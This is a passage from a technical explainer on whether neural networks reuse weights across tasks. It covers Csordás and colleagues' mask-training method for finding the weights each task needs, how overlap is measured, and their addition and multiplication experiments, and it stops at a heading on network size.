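# Do neural networks reuse weights across tasks, and what determines weight sharing in trained models?

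## What it means for a network to reuse weights

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are right. Most networks have to do more than one thing. Two abilities may depend on the same weights or on different ones, and we can't tell which from the outputs alone.

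Suppose a network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must return two sums, a+b and c+d. It could learn one adder and send each pair through the same weights, or it could learn two adders that share no weights. Either network would get every sum right. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) gave networks this task in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, and the networks mostly learned two separate adders.

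The example involves two properties that are easy to confuse, though a network can have either without the other. *Specialisation* means that a network uses different weights for different functions. *Reuse* means that it uses the same weights for the same function wherever that function comes up. Suppose there is a third job, computing the product a×b. One network might have one set of weights for multiplying and a separate set for adding each pair. It specialises, because adding and multiplying use different weights, but it does not reuse weights across the two sums. Another network might use all its weights for all three jobs. Both sums then use the same weights, but so does the product, so no part of the network is specific to addition. Csordás and colleagues would not count this second network as modular.

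Both properties come in degrees. Two adders may share a tenth of their weights, or nine tenths. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes specialisation as the extent to which a subnetwork (some of the weights, with all the others set to zero) can do its part of the job independently. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) places networks built from modules on a scale that runs from each module handling its own rule to all modules contributing about equally to all rules. The degree can also vary within one network. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five related rules, with a penalty that favours few connections. They found that weights near the input tended to serve several rules, while weights in deeper layers tended to serve fewer.

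### The parts of a network

A *unit* is one node of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

$$h = \phi(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

A network's units are arranged in *layers*. Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe a *feedforward* network as a chain of functions, one per layer, in which each layer takes the previous layer's values as its input. The last layer is the output layer, and the layers between the input and the output layer are hidden layers. The weights far outnumber the units. Csordás and colleagues used feedforward networks with layers of 2,000 units for their arithmetic tasks, and two such layers have four million weights between them.

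Training starts from random weights. A *loss* function L measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and *gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. For the two sums, the loss is the error on a+b plus the error on c+d. A weight that both sums use therefore receives corrections from both, and a weight that only one sum uses receives corrections from that one. No term in the loss counts adders. A network with one and a network with two can both bring it down to zero, so something other than the loss has to settle which of them training produces. The usual name for this something is *inductive bias*: the tendency of an architecture and a training method to find one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

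These experiments represent each digit with a *one-hot* encoding, a group of ten units in which the unit for that digit is 1 and the rest are 0. A two-digit number takes two groups, so 57 has a 1 in the "5" unit of the first group and the "7" unit of the second. Four input numbers fill 80 units, and two output sums fill 40. The network adds *modulo 100*, keeping only the last two digits, so 57 + 68 gives 25 rather than 125 and every answer fits into two groups of ten. The encoding does not indicate that 7 is one more than 6, so the network has to learn addition, including carrying, entirely from examples.

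A feedforward network processes its input in a single pass, while a *recurrent* network works through a sequence of steps, combining the new input at each step with a hidden state from the previous step. A recurrent network can, at least in principle, process one pair of numbers and then the other. In most of the older experiments, the recurrent network is an *LSTM* (long short-term memory). The textbook section *Neural Models for Sequences* explains that an LSTM keeps its memory unless new information replaces it. *Gates*, units with values between 0 and 1, multiply the contents of the memory to control what the network drops, adds and passes on.

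The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. In every layer, an *attention* step mixes information from other positions in the text into each list, in proportions that depend on the content. A small feedforward network then transforms each list separately.

### Sharing by design and sharing by training

Engineers often force parts of a network to use the same weights, which is called *weight tying*. A convolutional network slides one small grid of weights across the whole image. The textbook section *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that without weight tying, a network would have to learn to recognise cats in the bottom left corner separately from cats in the top middle. Recurrent networks tie weights across time. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* treats them as feedforward networks with one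 layer per time step, where all layers have the same parameters. More recently, looped transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) contrasts this with the standard design, where each extra block of computation adds another set of weights to store.

In all these networks, the architecture determines which weights are shared. For a+b and c+d, *weight sharing* instead means an overlap, found after training, between the weights that the two tasks depend on. Nobody designs this overlap, and there may be none.

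Tying weights does not guarantee that a network reuses them for the same operation. An LSTM applies one block of weights at every step, but inside that block some weights may add a and b while others add c and d. Transformers have a different limit, which is that each layer has its own weights. Csordás and colleagues observe that a transformer could compute a×b + c×d with a single multiplier, applied to both products in the same layer. It could not do this for a×b×c, because the second multiplication needs the result of the first and so has to happen in a later layer.

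### Why shared units do not mean shared weights

Unit activity does not show whether two tasks share weights, because units may be mere "wires", as Csordás and colleagues argue. For example, a unit $h = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ might receive only $x_1$ in task A, with $x_2$ at zero, and the reverse in task B. The unit is active in both tasks, but A depends on $w_1$ and B on $w_2$. If the tasks also use different outgoing weights, they share only the unit itself. Csordás and colleagues give the example of an LSTM gate, which either the input or the hidden state can control through different weights leading to the same gating units. Two tasks that depend on the same weight do, however, share the units at its two ends.

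Two functions can run through the same units and still be separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, examined recurrent networks in which no grouping of the units separated two tasks well. They then looked at *directions*, which are fixed mixtures of many units, and found that deleting one set of directions damaged mainly one task, while deleting another set damaged mainly the other.

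This has an awkward consequence for weights too, which four of them are enough to show. Let two units feed two others through the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Task A always sends in equal values, such as (1, 1), and the network doubles them to (2, 2). Task B always sends in opposite values, such as (1, −1), and the network quadruples them to (4, −4). Changing any one weight spoils both answers, so both tasks need every weight, and a simple count shows complete overlap. But the tasks compute different things, and one could change all four weights together in a way that alters the factor for A without affecting B. Overlap is therefore evidence of reuse, but not proof. It is most informative when we know in advance how much the tasks should share, as with two identical additions. In other cases, Csordás and colleagues prefer to train a mask over the frozen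 network to find the weights that one task needs, then remove those weights and see how the other task is affected.

### Routing

Suppose a network already has a good adder for a and b in its hidden layers. To use it for c and d, the network must deliver them to the adder in the same form as a and b, then send the answer to a different set of output units. This is called *routing*, which means sending data from the right source to the right place without changing what the network computes on it. A function call handles routing in an ordinary computer program, but a neural network must use its weights, which also transform whatever passes through them.

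Let $x_1$ be the 40 input values that encode a and b, and $x_2$ the 40 that encode c and d. Leaving out the constants, the first hidden layer receives $W_1x_1 + W_2x_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are separate weights because they connect to different input units. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ were equal and the network received one pair at a time, the later layers would get the same input whether two numbers arrived as a and b or as c and d. But $W_1$ and $W_2$ begin as unrelated random numbers, and the loss has no term that favors making them alike.

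Csordás and colleagues made a network that uses one adder for both sums. They took a trained network and copied the input and output weights for one pair over those for the other, after which both sums depended on almost exactly the same hidden weights. The architecture therefore allows reuse, and whether gradient descent learns it without this intervention is a question about inductive bias.

### What depends on the answer

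The most obvious drawback of a second adder is that the network needs more training data. When one adder computes both a+b and c+d, every example of c+d also trains the weights that compute a+b. Two separate adders must each learn from their own examples of the 10,000 possible pairs of two-digit numbers (00 to 99). A second adder also takes more storage. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) considers the same function written in K programming languages. A model that represents the function once makes the same predictions as a model that represents it separately for each language, but stores K−1 fewer copies.

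Sharing weights can also cause forgetting. When a network trains on a new task, gradient descent changes the weights that task uses, which may worsen performance on any older task that depends on them. This is called *catastrophic interference*, or catastrophic forgetting, and it doesn't affect tasks that use separate weights. More sharing is therefore not necessarily better. Ideally, tasks would share weights only where they need the same function.

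Reuse also affects how well a network generalizes beyond its training examples. Csordás and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that computes a×b and (c+d)×e, with a, b, c and d drawn from the same range. The sum c+d can be larger than any a seen in training. If the network used the same weights for both multiplications, it would learn to multiply these larger values from the second expression and could then handle them in the first. Reuse matters for new combinations of familiar parts too. A network that can carry out "walk twice" and "jump" should be able to carry out "jump twice", but it is hard to see how it could if its weights for "twice" worked only for walking. Reuse seems necessary for this but may not be enough, since the network must also be able to feed the result of one function into another.

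Weight reuse also affects whether researchers can understand a network part by part. If a network uses the same weights for all addition, a researcher can study, repair or remove that ability in one place. If it has two separate adders, an explanation of the first may not hold for the second, and repairing one doesn't change the other.

### Two candidate causes

Two tasks might share weights because they are similar, or because they use the same input and output units. If similarity determines sharing, two addition tasks would use the same weights because they call for the same computation, while addition and multiplication would use different ones. If the input and output units determine it, the kind of computation matters less. Tasks with the same input units must use the same first connections from the start of training, whatever they go on to compute, while tasks with separate inputs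 and outputs start with separate first and last connections.

The two answers predict different results in experiments that are easy to set up. When a network computes a+b and c+d on separate input and output units, it should learn one adder if task similarity determines sharing, but two if sharing depends on common inputs and outputs. When it computes addition and multiplication on the same units, the first answer predicts separate weights and the second predicts shared ones. Either experiment alone is weak evidence, because network size may also affect sharing. A network with layers of 2,000 units might learn two adders simply because it has room for them, and Csordás and colleagues warn that networks too small to fit their task well tend to share more.

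## Finding the weights a task depends on

A network with layers of 2,000 units has millions of weights, so no one could pick out by eye the ones that add two numbers. Csordás and colleagues find them with a second round of training. They freeze the weights of a trained network and train a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The mask removes every weight marked 0 and leaves the others unchanged. They train it to keep as few weights as possible while the network can still do one chosen task.

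### Training a mask

Gradient descent changes values in small steps, so it can't directly train a mask whose values are only 0 or 1. Fractional values would rescale the weights, which might change what the network computes, so Csordás and colleagues train the probability of keeping each weight instead. Each weight $i$ has an adjustable number $l_i$, called a *logit*, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$ turns into a probability. All logits start near 2.2, which gives each weight about a 0.9 chance of being kept, so the network starts out nearly intact. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) mentions networks that learned nothing because their mask values started too low, which in effect set the whole network to zero.

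At each training step the program draws a random mask from these probabilities. For every weight it takes two random numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computes

$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the *Gumbel-sigmoid*. The subtracted term is random noise centred on zero, so a higher logit makes $s_i$ more likely to exceed 0.5, in which case the weight is kept for this step. The probability of keeping it is exactly $\sigma(l_i)$, because $s_i > 0.5$ when $l_i > \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)$, which rearranges to $U_1 > U_2^{k}$ with $k = e^{l_i}$. For a given $U_2$ this has probability $1 - U_2^{k}$, and averaging over $U_2$ gives $1 - 1/(k+1)$, which equals $\sigma(l_i)$. The temperature $\tau$ affects only the gradients, not this probability, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1 throughout.

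The number $s_i$ is still a fraction. The *straight-through estimator* rounds it while leaving a gradient to follow:

$$b_i = [\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i]_{\text{stop}} + s_i$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}$ is 1 if $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" marks the bracket as a constant for computing gradients. In the forward pass the two $s_i$ cancel, and the network runs with the weight $w_i' = w_i b_i$, which is either $w_i$ or zero. In the backward pass the gradient flows only through the last $s_i$, as if there had been no rounding. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the errors don't accumulate from layer to layer, because the rounding applies to the weights and each gradient path passes through it at most once. To reduce sampling noise, Csordás and colleagues divide each batch of examples into four to eight parts and give each part its own random mask.

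The training examples now come from one task only, say addition. To the loss on that task, the procedure adds a penalty $\alpha\sum_i l_i$, where α sets its strength. The gradient for one logit then has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial l_i} = w_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i'}\cdot\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau} + \alpha$$

The second part pushes every logit down by the same amount. The first part counteracts this if removing the weight makes the task worse, and is zero if the weight makes no difference to the task. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities end up near 0 or 1, so few are close to this threshold.

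The procedure is then repeated for the second task on the same frozen weights. For their arithmetic networks, Csordás and colleagues trained each mask for 20,000 steps, as long as they had trained the network. In their conference slides, they use the two finished masks to sort the weights into four groups: those used only for the first task, those used only for the second, shared weights and unused weights.

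Other versions of the procedure differ in how they turn continuous numbers into zeros and ones. *Piggyback* (2018), by Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, gives each weight an adjustable score and keeps the weight if its score is above a fixed threshold, without any randomness. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes *subnetwork probing*, which stretches the random sigmoid value to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to between 0 and 1. Many entries become exactly 0 or 1 during training, but some remain fractions until a final rounding. The penalty is on the expected number of nonzero entries.

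### How strong to make the penalty

The value of α can make two tasks appear to share weights when they don't. Suppose each task needs a tenth of a network's weights, and the tasks have none of these in common. A strong enough penalty gives two masks that don't overlap. If the penalty is so weak that both masks also keep the same useless 60% of the network, the masks share three quarters of their combined weights, and the network seems to specialise very little. If the penalty is too strong, it removes weights that a task needs, including some that the tasks may share, and accuracy falls.

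Csordás and colleagues choose α by training a mask on all the tasks together. They raise α until accuracy begins to drop, then lower it until the masked network has, for example, more than 95% of its original accuracy. In their addition and multiplication experiments, the exact value of α had little effect on the amount of sharing, and a value chosen for one network size worked for another. The learning rate and the number of steps also need tuning, but they found that these matter less.

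Light pruning may partly explain the high weight sharing reported in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues trained masks on two networks that steer an agent towards a chosen target. In one, the agent collects objects of a given colour in a simple grid world. In the other, a simulated underwater vehicle looks for a given species. Pruning removed about 13% of the weights in the first network and 33% in the second, and every task used 97% and 98% of the remaining weights, respectively. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of shared knowledge, arguing that redundant weights would probably have been pruned. But that depends on how strong the pruning penalty was, and a mask that keeps 87% of a network is a weak test of which weights are necessary.

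The sharing could still be real, since the tasks are close variants with the same inputs and outputs, apart from the inputs that specify the target. In the grid world, the masked networks also generally did best on the task their mask came from, so the small set of task-specific weights does matter. Over 80% of those weights connect to the inputs that specify the target.

### Measuring the overlap

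Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap between two masks in two ways. If A and B are the sets of weights that the masks keep, and |A| is the number of weights in A, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of shared weights divided by the number that at least one task uses. *Intersection over minimum* (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set. Both are 0 when the tasks share nothing and 1 when they use exactly the same weights.

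IoU and IoMin diverge when one task needs many more weights than the other. In Csordás and colleagues' feedforward network, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. At that ratio, if addition uses 1,000 weights, multiplication uses 3,800. If all 1,000 addition weights also serve multiplication, sharing is at its maximum and the IoMin is 1, but the IoU is only 1,000/3,800, or about 0.26. If half of the addition weights serve multiplication, the IoMin is 0.5 and the IoU is 500/4,300, or about 0.12. An IoU of 0.2 could therefore mean that two tasks use largely separate weights, or that one task shares almost all of its weights with the other.

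IoMin can be high by chance when one mask is large. If one mask keeps 90% of the network, even a small random set of weights will have about 90% of its members in it. Chance overlap also affects IoU. Two masks that each keep a random share p of the weights have an expected IoU of roughly p/(2−p), which is under 0.03 at p = 0.05 and 0.33 at p = 0.5. An IoU of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for the sparser masks but not for the denser ones.

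A single figure for the whole network can also be misleading, because some layers are far bigger than others. With 80 inputs and layers of 2,000 units, the first layer has 160,000 weights and the next has four million. Two tasks could share every weight in the first layer with little effect on the overall figure. Csordás and colleagues therefore plot the overlap layer by layer.

### Removing weights and testing the rest

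Csordás and colleagues rely on accuracy rather than overlap where they can, because nobody knows how much most pairs of tasks should share. Accuracy is easy to interpret because its scale is familiar. For a two-digit answer, guessing gives 1% and a perfect network gives 100%. They run the network with the mask for task A and test it on both A and B. They then *invert* the mask, swapping its zeros and ones, which removes the weights that A was found to need and keeps all the others, whether or not the network uses them.

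The expected results depend on how the two tasks use the weights:

| Weights the tasks need | A's mask, tested on A | A's mask, tested on B | Inverted mask, tested on A | Inverted mask, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in common | high | low | low | high |
| Some in common | high | low | low | usually low |
| All of B's are among A's | high | high | low | low |

The last column is the most informative. If the network can still perform B without any of the weights in A's mask, B doesn't depend on those weights, whatever the overlap figures are. If it can't, the test doesn't show how much the two tasks share, because losing a few essential shared weights can harm performance on B as much as losing a few million. Csordás and colleagues therefore limit the inverted test to finding weights that are entirely separate.

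The test still depends on a suitable penalty. If the penalty is too weak, A's mask keeps most of the network, so inverting the mask removes most of the network and B fails whether or not it uses the weights A needs. Too strong a penalty is easier to detect, because A then performs badly under its own mask.

The choice of task also matters. Csordás and colleagues always train the mask on part of the original training data, so that it only has to pick out an ability the network has already learned. In principle, one could train a mask on anything the network can do, including problems it never saw in training. When accuracy can't settle the question and they have to rely on the amount of sharing, they advise drawing conclusions only if the measured figure is far from a reference value, such as under 20% where one would expect 100%. They also used their network with hand-copied weights to check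 that masks can detect sharing at all.

### Can a mask create the function it finds?

Masks can also make an untrained network perform a task. Zhou and colleagues took networks with random weights and trained only a mask. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a random network gets about 10% right. With a trained mask it got 95.3%, while an ordinary trained network of the same design got 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a masked random network got 65.4%, against 75.4% for a trained one. When Zhou and colleagues also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, the gap on MNIST closed. They concluded that masking is a kind of training.

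Setting different weights to zero can make the same unit respond to different patterns. Mallya and colleagues give the example of a unit with incoming weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1), which can become (0.1, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0). Four weights allow 16 such variants, and a million weights allow 2 to the power of a million. *Piggyback* shows that this kind of masking can adapt a trained network to a new task. Mallya and colleagues froze a network trained to classify everyday photographs, gave it a new output layer, and trained a mask to select which weights to keep for a new set of images. The error on bird species was 21.0%, compared with 21.3% for a separate network with all its weights retrained and 36.5% when only the new output layer was trained.

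This is a serious problem for using masks to identify the weights a network uses. If masking random weights can produce a subnetwork that adds, then finding weights that add doesn't prove that the network was using them to add. Two masks might also fail to overlap just because they select different sets of weights that can add.

Csordás and colleagues tested for this by masking only half of each network, either the layers near the input or the later ones. If a mask had built a new computation, it would probably produce intermediate values that the unmasked half couldn't use, and accuracy would collapse. They tested feedforward networks and an LSTM on the arithmetic tasks, a transformer that translates commands such as "jump twice" into moves, and a small image classifier. In almost every case, accuracy dropped only a little.

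The exception was the large feedforward network that computes two sums. Masking its early layers reduced its accuracy much further, though it stayed well above chance. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this network had far more weights than it needed and had learned several parallel pathways that all contribute to the answer. Masking the early layers would then remove the first part of some pathways, and the remaining parts would produce errors. A smaller version, with layers of 800 units instead of 2,000, behaved like all the others, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The exception is unfortunate because the two-sum task provides the most direct evidence against reuse.

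They give three further reasons why their results might differ from Zhou and colleagues'. First, training has tuned the subnetworks to the task, so fewer unrelated ones may happen to work. Second, the mask trains on part of the original data, so the best available solution is normally the one the network already has. Third, random networks with masks do worse as tasks get harder. The second reason seems the weakest, because the penalty rewards small masks and might favour a smaller solution than the network's own. The half-masking test makes it unlikely that masking produced entirely new solutions in most of these networks, but it can't rule out changes inside the masked half that leave its output usable.

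Another safeguard is to train the mask to reproduce the full network's outputs, including its errors, as Liu and colleagues did. This prevents training from selecting a mask that solves the task better than the full network does, but the masked network could still compute the same outputs in a different way.

### Stable masks and redundant weights

Mask training is random, so a second run might pick different weights. To measure this, Csordás and colleagues trained ten small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, chose ten random pairs of classes for each classifier, and trained two masks on each pair. They used pairs of classes to make the masks as sparse as possible, because they thought sparse masks might be less stable. The two masks had a mean IoU of 93.26%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Unrelated masks would have to keep about 96% of the weights to overlap that much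 by chance.

Repeated runs therefore account for a difference of around seven points, far less than the gap between an IoU of 20% and one of 90%. But the test used image classifiers with about 390,000 weights. The arithmetic networks have more than ten million, which leaves more room for spare copies of a function, so their masks may be less stable.

*Double-Scoring* (2026), which looks for masks on frozen networks, describes effective masks as highly redundant, meaning that many different masks give comparable behaviour. Training can still produce a stable mask, because a procedure that starts from the same place every time may keep arriving at the same one of many good masks.

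Redundancy can hide weight sharing when a network holds two copies of a function and uses both. Task A needs only one copy, so the penalty removes the other from its mask. Task B's mask may keep the copy that A's mask dropped. The two masks then have no overlap, even though both tasks use both copies. Mask training finds weights that are *enough* for a task, which may be only some of the weights the task uses. The inverted test can expose this, because task A will still work without the weights in its mask.

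Something similar happened in the networks that compute two sums. Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask for one sum in the hidden layers only and left the input and output layers complete. Accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. When they instead restricted the input and output layers to the weights that the full task needs, that sum failed again. They think the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem fairly well, but they could not explain this behaviour.

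Redundancy can make a mask lose a function altogether. Suppose ten weights are interchangeable and the task needs any one of them. If each has a 0.4 chance of being kept, all ten are missing in only 0.6% of the random masks, so the network performs the task well throughout training. The final threshold then drops every weight whose chance of being kept is below 0.5, which is all ten. Csordás and colleagues had this problem with the network that translates commands. It represented each word as a list of numbers that was longer than a vocabulary of 13 input words required, and the threshold deleted an entire layer of input connections. Shortening the lists to 16 numbers solved the problem.

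One remedy is to also run the network with the mask inverted, using only the weights the mask leaves out, and train the mask to push those answers towards random. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) does this by adding a term to the loss, still using Gumbel-sigmoid masks. If the mask left out a complete second copy, the inverted network would still answer correctly and the loss would be high. The mask therefore has to include at least part of every copy.

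### Testing one weight at a time

Instead of searching for a set of weights, one can silence each weight on its own and see how much the output changes. Shi and colleagues do this in their networks with five rules. For rule r and weight q, the score is

$$S^{\text{abl}}_{r,q} = \mathbb{E}_x\left\| f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $f_r(x)$ is the network's output for the rule, $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the output with weight q set to zero, and the average runs over the inputs. This is *single-weight ablation*. There is no mask to train and no random starting point, and each test removes only one weight, so it can hardly assemble a new function. It is slow, however. Shi and colleagues' networks have 194,700 weights, and each one needs its own run through the data.

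*Taylor scoring* estimates the same effect from gradients:

$$S^{\text{tay}}_{r,q} = \theta_q^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left\|\frac{\partial f_r(x)}{\partial \theta_q}\right\|^2$$

where $\theta_q$ is the value of the weight. The derivative tells how fast the output changes as the weight moves, and multiplying by $\theta_q$ extends that rate in a straight line all the way to zero. The output has several parts, and to avoid computing a gradient for each, Shi and colleagues multiply the parts by random signs, +1 or −1, add them up and take one gradient of the sum. On average the cross terms cancel and leave the correct total. They repeat this with four sets of signs.

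Taylor scores and ablation can both miss weights that a task depends on. Suppose a unit outputs the smaller of 1 and its total input. If one weight supplies an input of 3, ablating it reduces the output from 1 to 0, but its Taylor score is zero because a small change to the weight leaves the total above 1 and the output unchanged. If two weights supply 1 each, ablating them one at a time leaves the output at 1, so each gets an ablation score of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. Mask training would handle this second case better because it tries many combinations of missing weights. Under the right penalty, it would keep one of the two, though which one would be arbitrary.

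Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scores for single weights may miss interactions and redundant pathways, and that removing many weights at once can change the network's activity so much that the scores no longer apply. They therefore test the selected weights together by silencing all the others and measuring accuracy on each rule.

You can't tell from either score how many weights a task needs, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Shi and colleagues keep the top quarter of the weights in each layer for each rule, except those with scores close to zero. Unless many scores are that low, every rule gets the same number of weights, which hides any difference in size, such as the one between addition and multiplication. Two quarters of a layer chosen at random would also have an IoU of about 0.14. Mask training lets the number of weights vary with the task, but it uses a penalty that researchers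 have to tune.

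## Addition and multiplication through the same inputs and outputs

To find out whether a network uses different weights for different operations, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to both add and multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, so that 75+85 gives 60 and 43×25 gives 75. Both operations use the same input and output units. The two numbers take up 40 of the network's 42 inputs. Of the remaining two, one is set to 1 for addition and the other for multiplication. The answer takes up 20 outputs.

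The feedforward network has five layers of weights and 2,000 units in each of its four hidden layers, for a total of about 12.1 million weights. Csordás and colleagues made it this large because multiplication had needed many weights in early trials. The LSTM has two layers with a hidden state of 256 and only about 0.83 million weights. It receives the same question three times, and only its output at the third step counts. Larger LSTMs overfitted, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

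Csordás and colleagues trained each network on a random mixture of additions and multiplications until it was nearly perfect at both, then froze the weights and trained one mask for each operation. Their results are averages over ten runs.

### Why separate weights are the informative result

Common inputs push the two operations together from the start. In any question, four digit units and one operation unit are active, so a unit in the first hidden layer computes

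$$h = \phi(w_0 + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + v)$$

where $d_1$ to $d_4$ are the weights from the active digit units and $v$ is the weight from the active operation unit. Between 12+45 and 12×45, only $v$ changes. If all these weights start as random numbers of similar size, and we ignore $w_0$, the totals for the two questions have a correlation of 4/5 across the hidden units. For 12+45 and 36+78, which have only the operation in common, it is 1/5. An untrained network therefore responds to an addition much as it responds to the multiplication of the same two numbers, and much less as it responds to another addition. Both operations also leave through the same output weights, so their corrections go to largely the same places.

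Any separation has to develop during training. These feedforward networks use the function φ(z) = max(0, z), so one way it can develop is for a unit to become inactive on one task. If the weight from the multiplication input to a unit becomes strongly negative, the unit outputs 0 for every multiplication. The digit weights leading into the unit and the weights leading out of it then have no effect on multiplication. Because the gradient through an inactive unit is zero, only additions train those weights from then on.

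The design favours shared weights, so we would learn little from finding them. If we found separate weights instead, that would suggest that training itself tends to assign different functions to different weights, since the loss doesn't require this separation.

### Where the masks overlap

In both networks, the two masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this extra sharing may come from a switching procedure that selects the operation. For example, a network could read the digits with the same weights for both operations, process them with different weights in the middle, and output either result through shared weights.

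Part of this pattern could come from layer size. In the feedforward network, the output layer has 40,000 weights and each middle layer has four million. Two masks of 4,000 random weights each would have about 400 in common in the output layer, but only about four in a middle layer. The real masks kept at most roughly 20,000 weights per layer, or about 0.5% of a middle layer, so even a modest overlap there is more than we would expect by chance.

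Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which Csordás and colleagues say partly explains the low intersection over union. They don't say why it needs so many, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. If the first number has the digits $a_1a_0$ and the second has $b_1b_0$, then

$$a \times b \equiv a_0b_0 + 10(a_1b_0 + a_0b_1) \pmod{100}$$

This takes three products of digits and two additions, whereas a+b takes only two sums of digits and a carry. The networks may not multiply this way, but whatever method they use, a product depends on the digits in a more complicated way than a sum does.

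### Removing one operation's weights

Csordás and colleagues tested each network with both masks and with both inverted masks, which remove exactly the weights that an operation was found to need. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Network and mask | Accuracy on a+b | Accuracy on a×b |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no mask | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.2 |
| Feedforward, addition's mask | 100 ± 0.0 | 0 ± 0.0 |
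| Feedforward, addition's weights removed | 13 ± 5.5 | 69 ± 9.7 |
| Feedforward, multiplication's mask | 1 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.0 |
| Feedforward, multiplication's weights removed | 20 ± 7.0 | 17 ± 5.8 |
| LSTM, no mask | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.1 |
| LSTM, addition's mask | 100 ± 0.0 | 3 ± 1.2 |
| LSTM, addition's weights removed | 2 ± 0.6 | 6 ± 0.8 |
| LSTM, multiplication's mask | 2 ± 0.6 | 100 ± 0.0 |
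| LSTM, multiplication's weights removed | 1 ± 0.2 | 2 ± 1.2 |

Removing all the weights in addition's mask leaves the feedforward network with 69% accuracy on multiplication, while removing those in multiplication's mask leaves it with only 20% accuracy on addition. If the two operations used entirely separate weights, both figures would be close to 100%.

The difference in size between the masks may account for much of this asymmetry. Suppose addition uses 1,000 weights, multiplication uses 3,800, and they share 500. Removing addition's weights would then remove 13% of multiplication's, while removing multiplication's weights would remove half of addition's. Multiplication may also benefit from spare weights, because the inverted mask restores all the weights that neither operation strictly needs.

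The scores between 13% and 20% suggest that some ability remained, but not necessarily a second copy of the operation. A network that always got the last digit of a sum right and guessed the other would already score 10%.

In the LSTM, accuracy on both operations collapses whichever mask is inverted. Even the 6% for multiplication is close to what a network could get without calculating anything. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 520 have a product ending in 00, so a network that always answered 00 would be right 5.2% of the time. The LSTM's two operations clearly depend on some of the same weights, though this test can't measure how many.

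### What the networks compute instead

The wrong answers show another difference between the two networks. Csordás and colleagues gave each network questions about the operation that its mask had not been trained on, and checked whether the answer was the sum, the product or neither:

| Network and mask | Question | Gives the sum | Gives the product | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, addition's mask | a×b | 99% | 0% | 1% |
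| Feedforward, multiplication's mask | a+b | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| LSTM, addition's mask | a×b | 21% | 3% | 75% |
| LSTM, multiplication's mask | a+b | 2% | 28% | 70% |

The feedforward network performs the mask's operation instead of the one in the question. The LSTM's answers mostly fit neither operation, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that its two operations are more intertwined.

The network's failure at multiplication under addition's mask is weak evidence of specialisation, because the mask trains only on additions. The input that indicates multiplication is always 0 during that training, so the weights leading out of it can't affect the loss, and the penalty removes them all. When the masked network later receives a multiplication, the signal to multiply can't reach the hidden layers. Even a network that used all its hidden weights for both operations would fail at multiplication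 under this mask.

*Break It Down* (2023) gives a further reason for caution here. It trained masks on a small language network with random weights, and the masked network did better on the subroutine the mask was trained for than on another. A mask can therefore favour one function even when the network has learned neither.

When the feedforward network has only the weights in addition's mask and the question is a multiplication, the addition input is also 0, so neither operation signal reaches the hidden layers. The network still adds in 99% of cases, so these weights evidently compute sums whether or not the addition signal is on. Likewise, the weights in multiplication's mask compute products with or without the multiplication signal. In the LSTM, the remaining weights usually give neither answer. The operations may be intertwined, as Csordás and colleagues think, but a simpler possibility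 is that the LSTM needs the addition signal to set its gates correctly for addition. Removing the signal would then spoil the answer even if addition shared few of its weights with multiplication.

### How network size changes the amount of sharing

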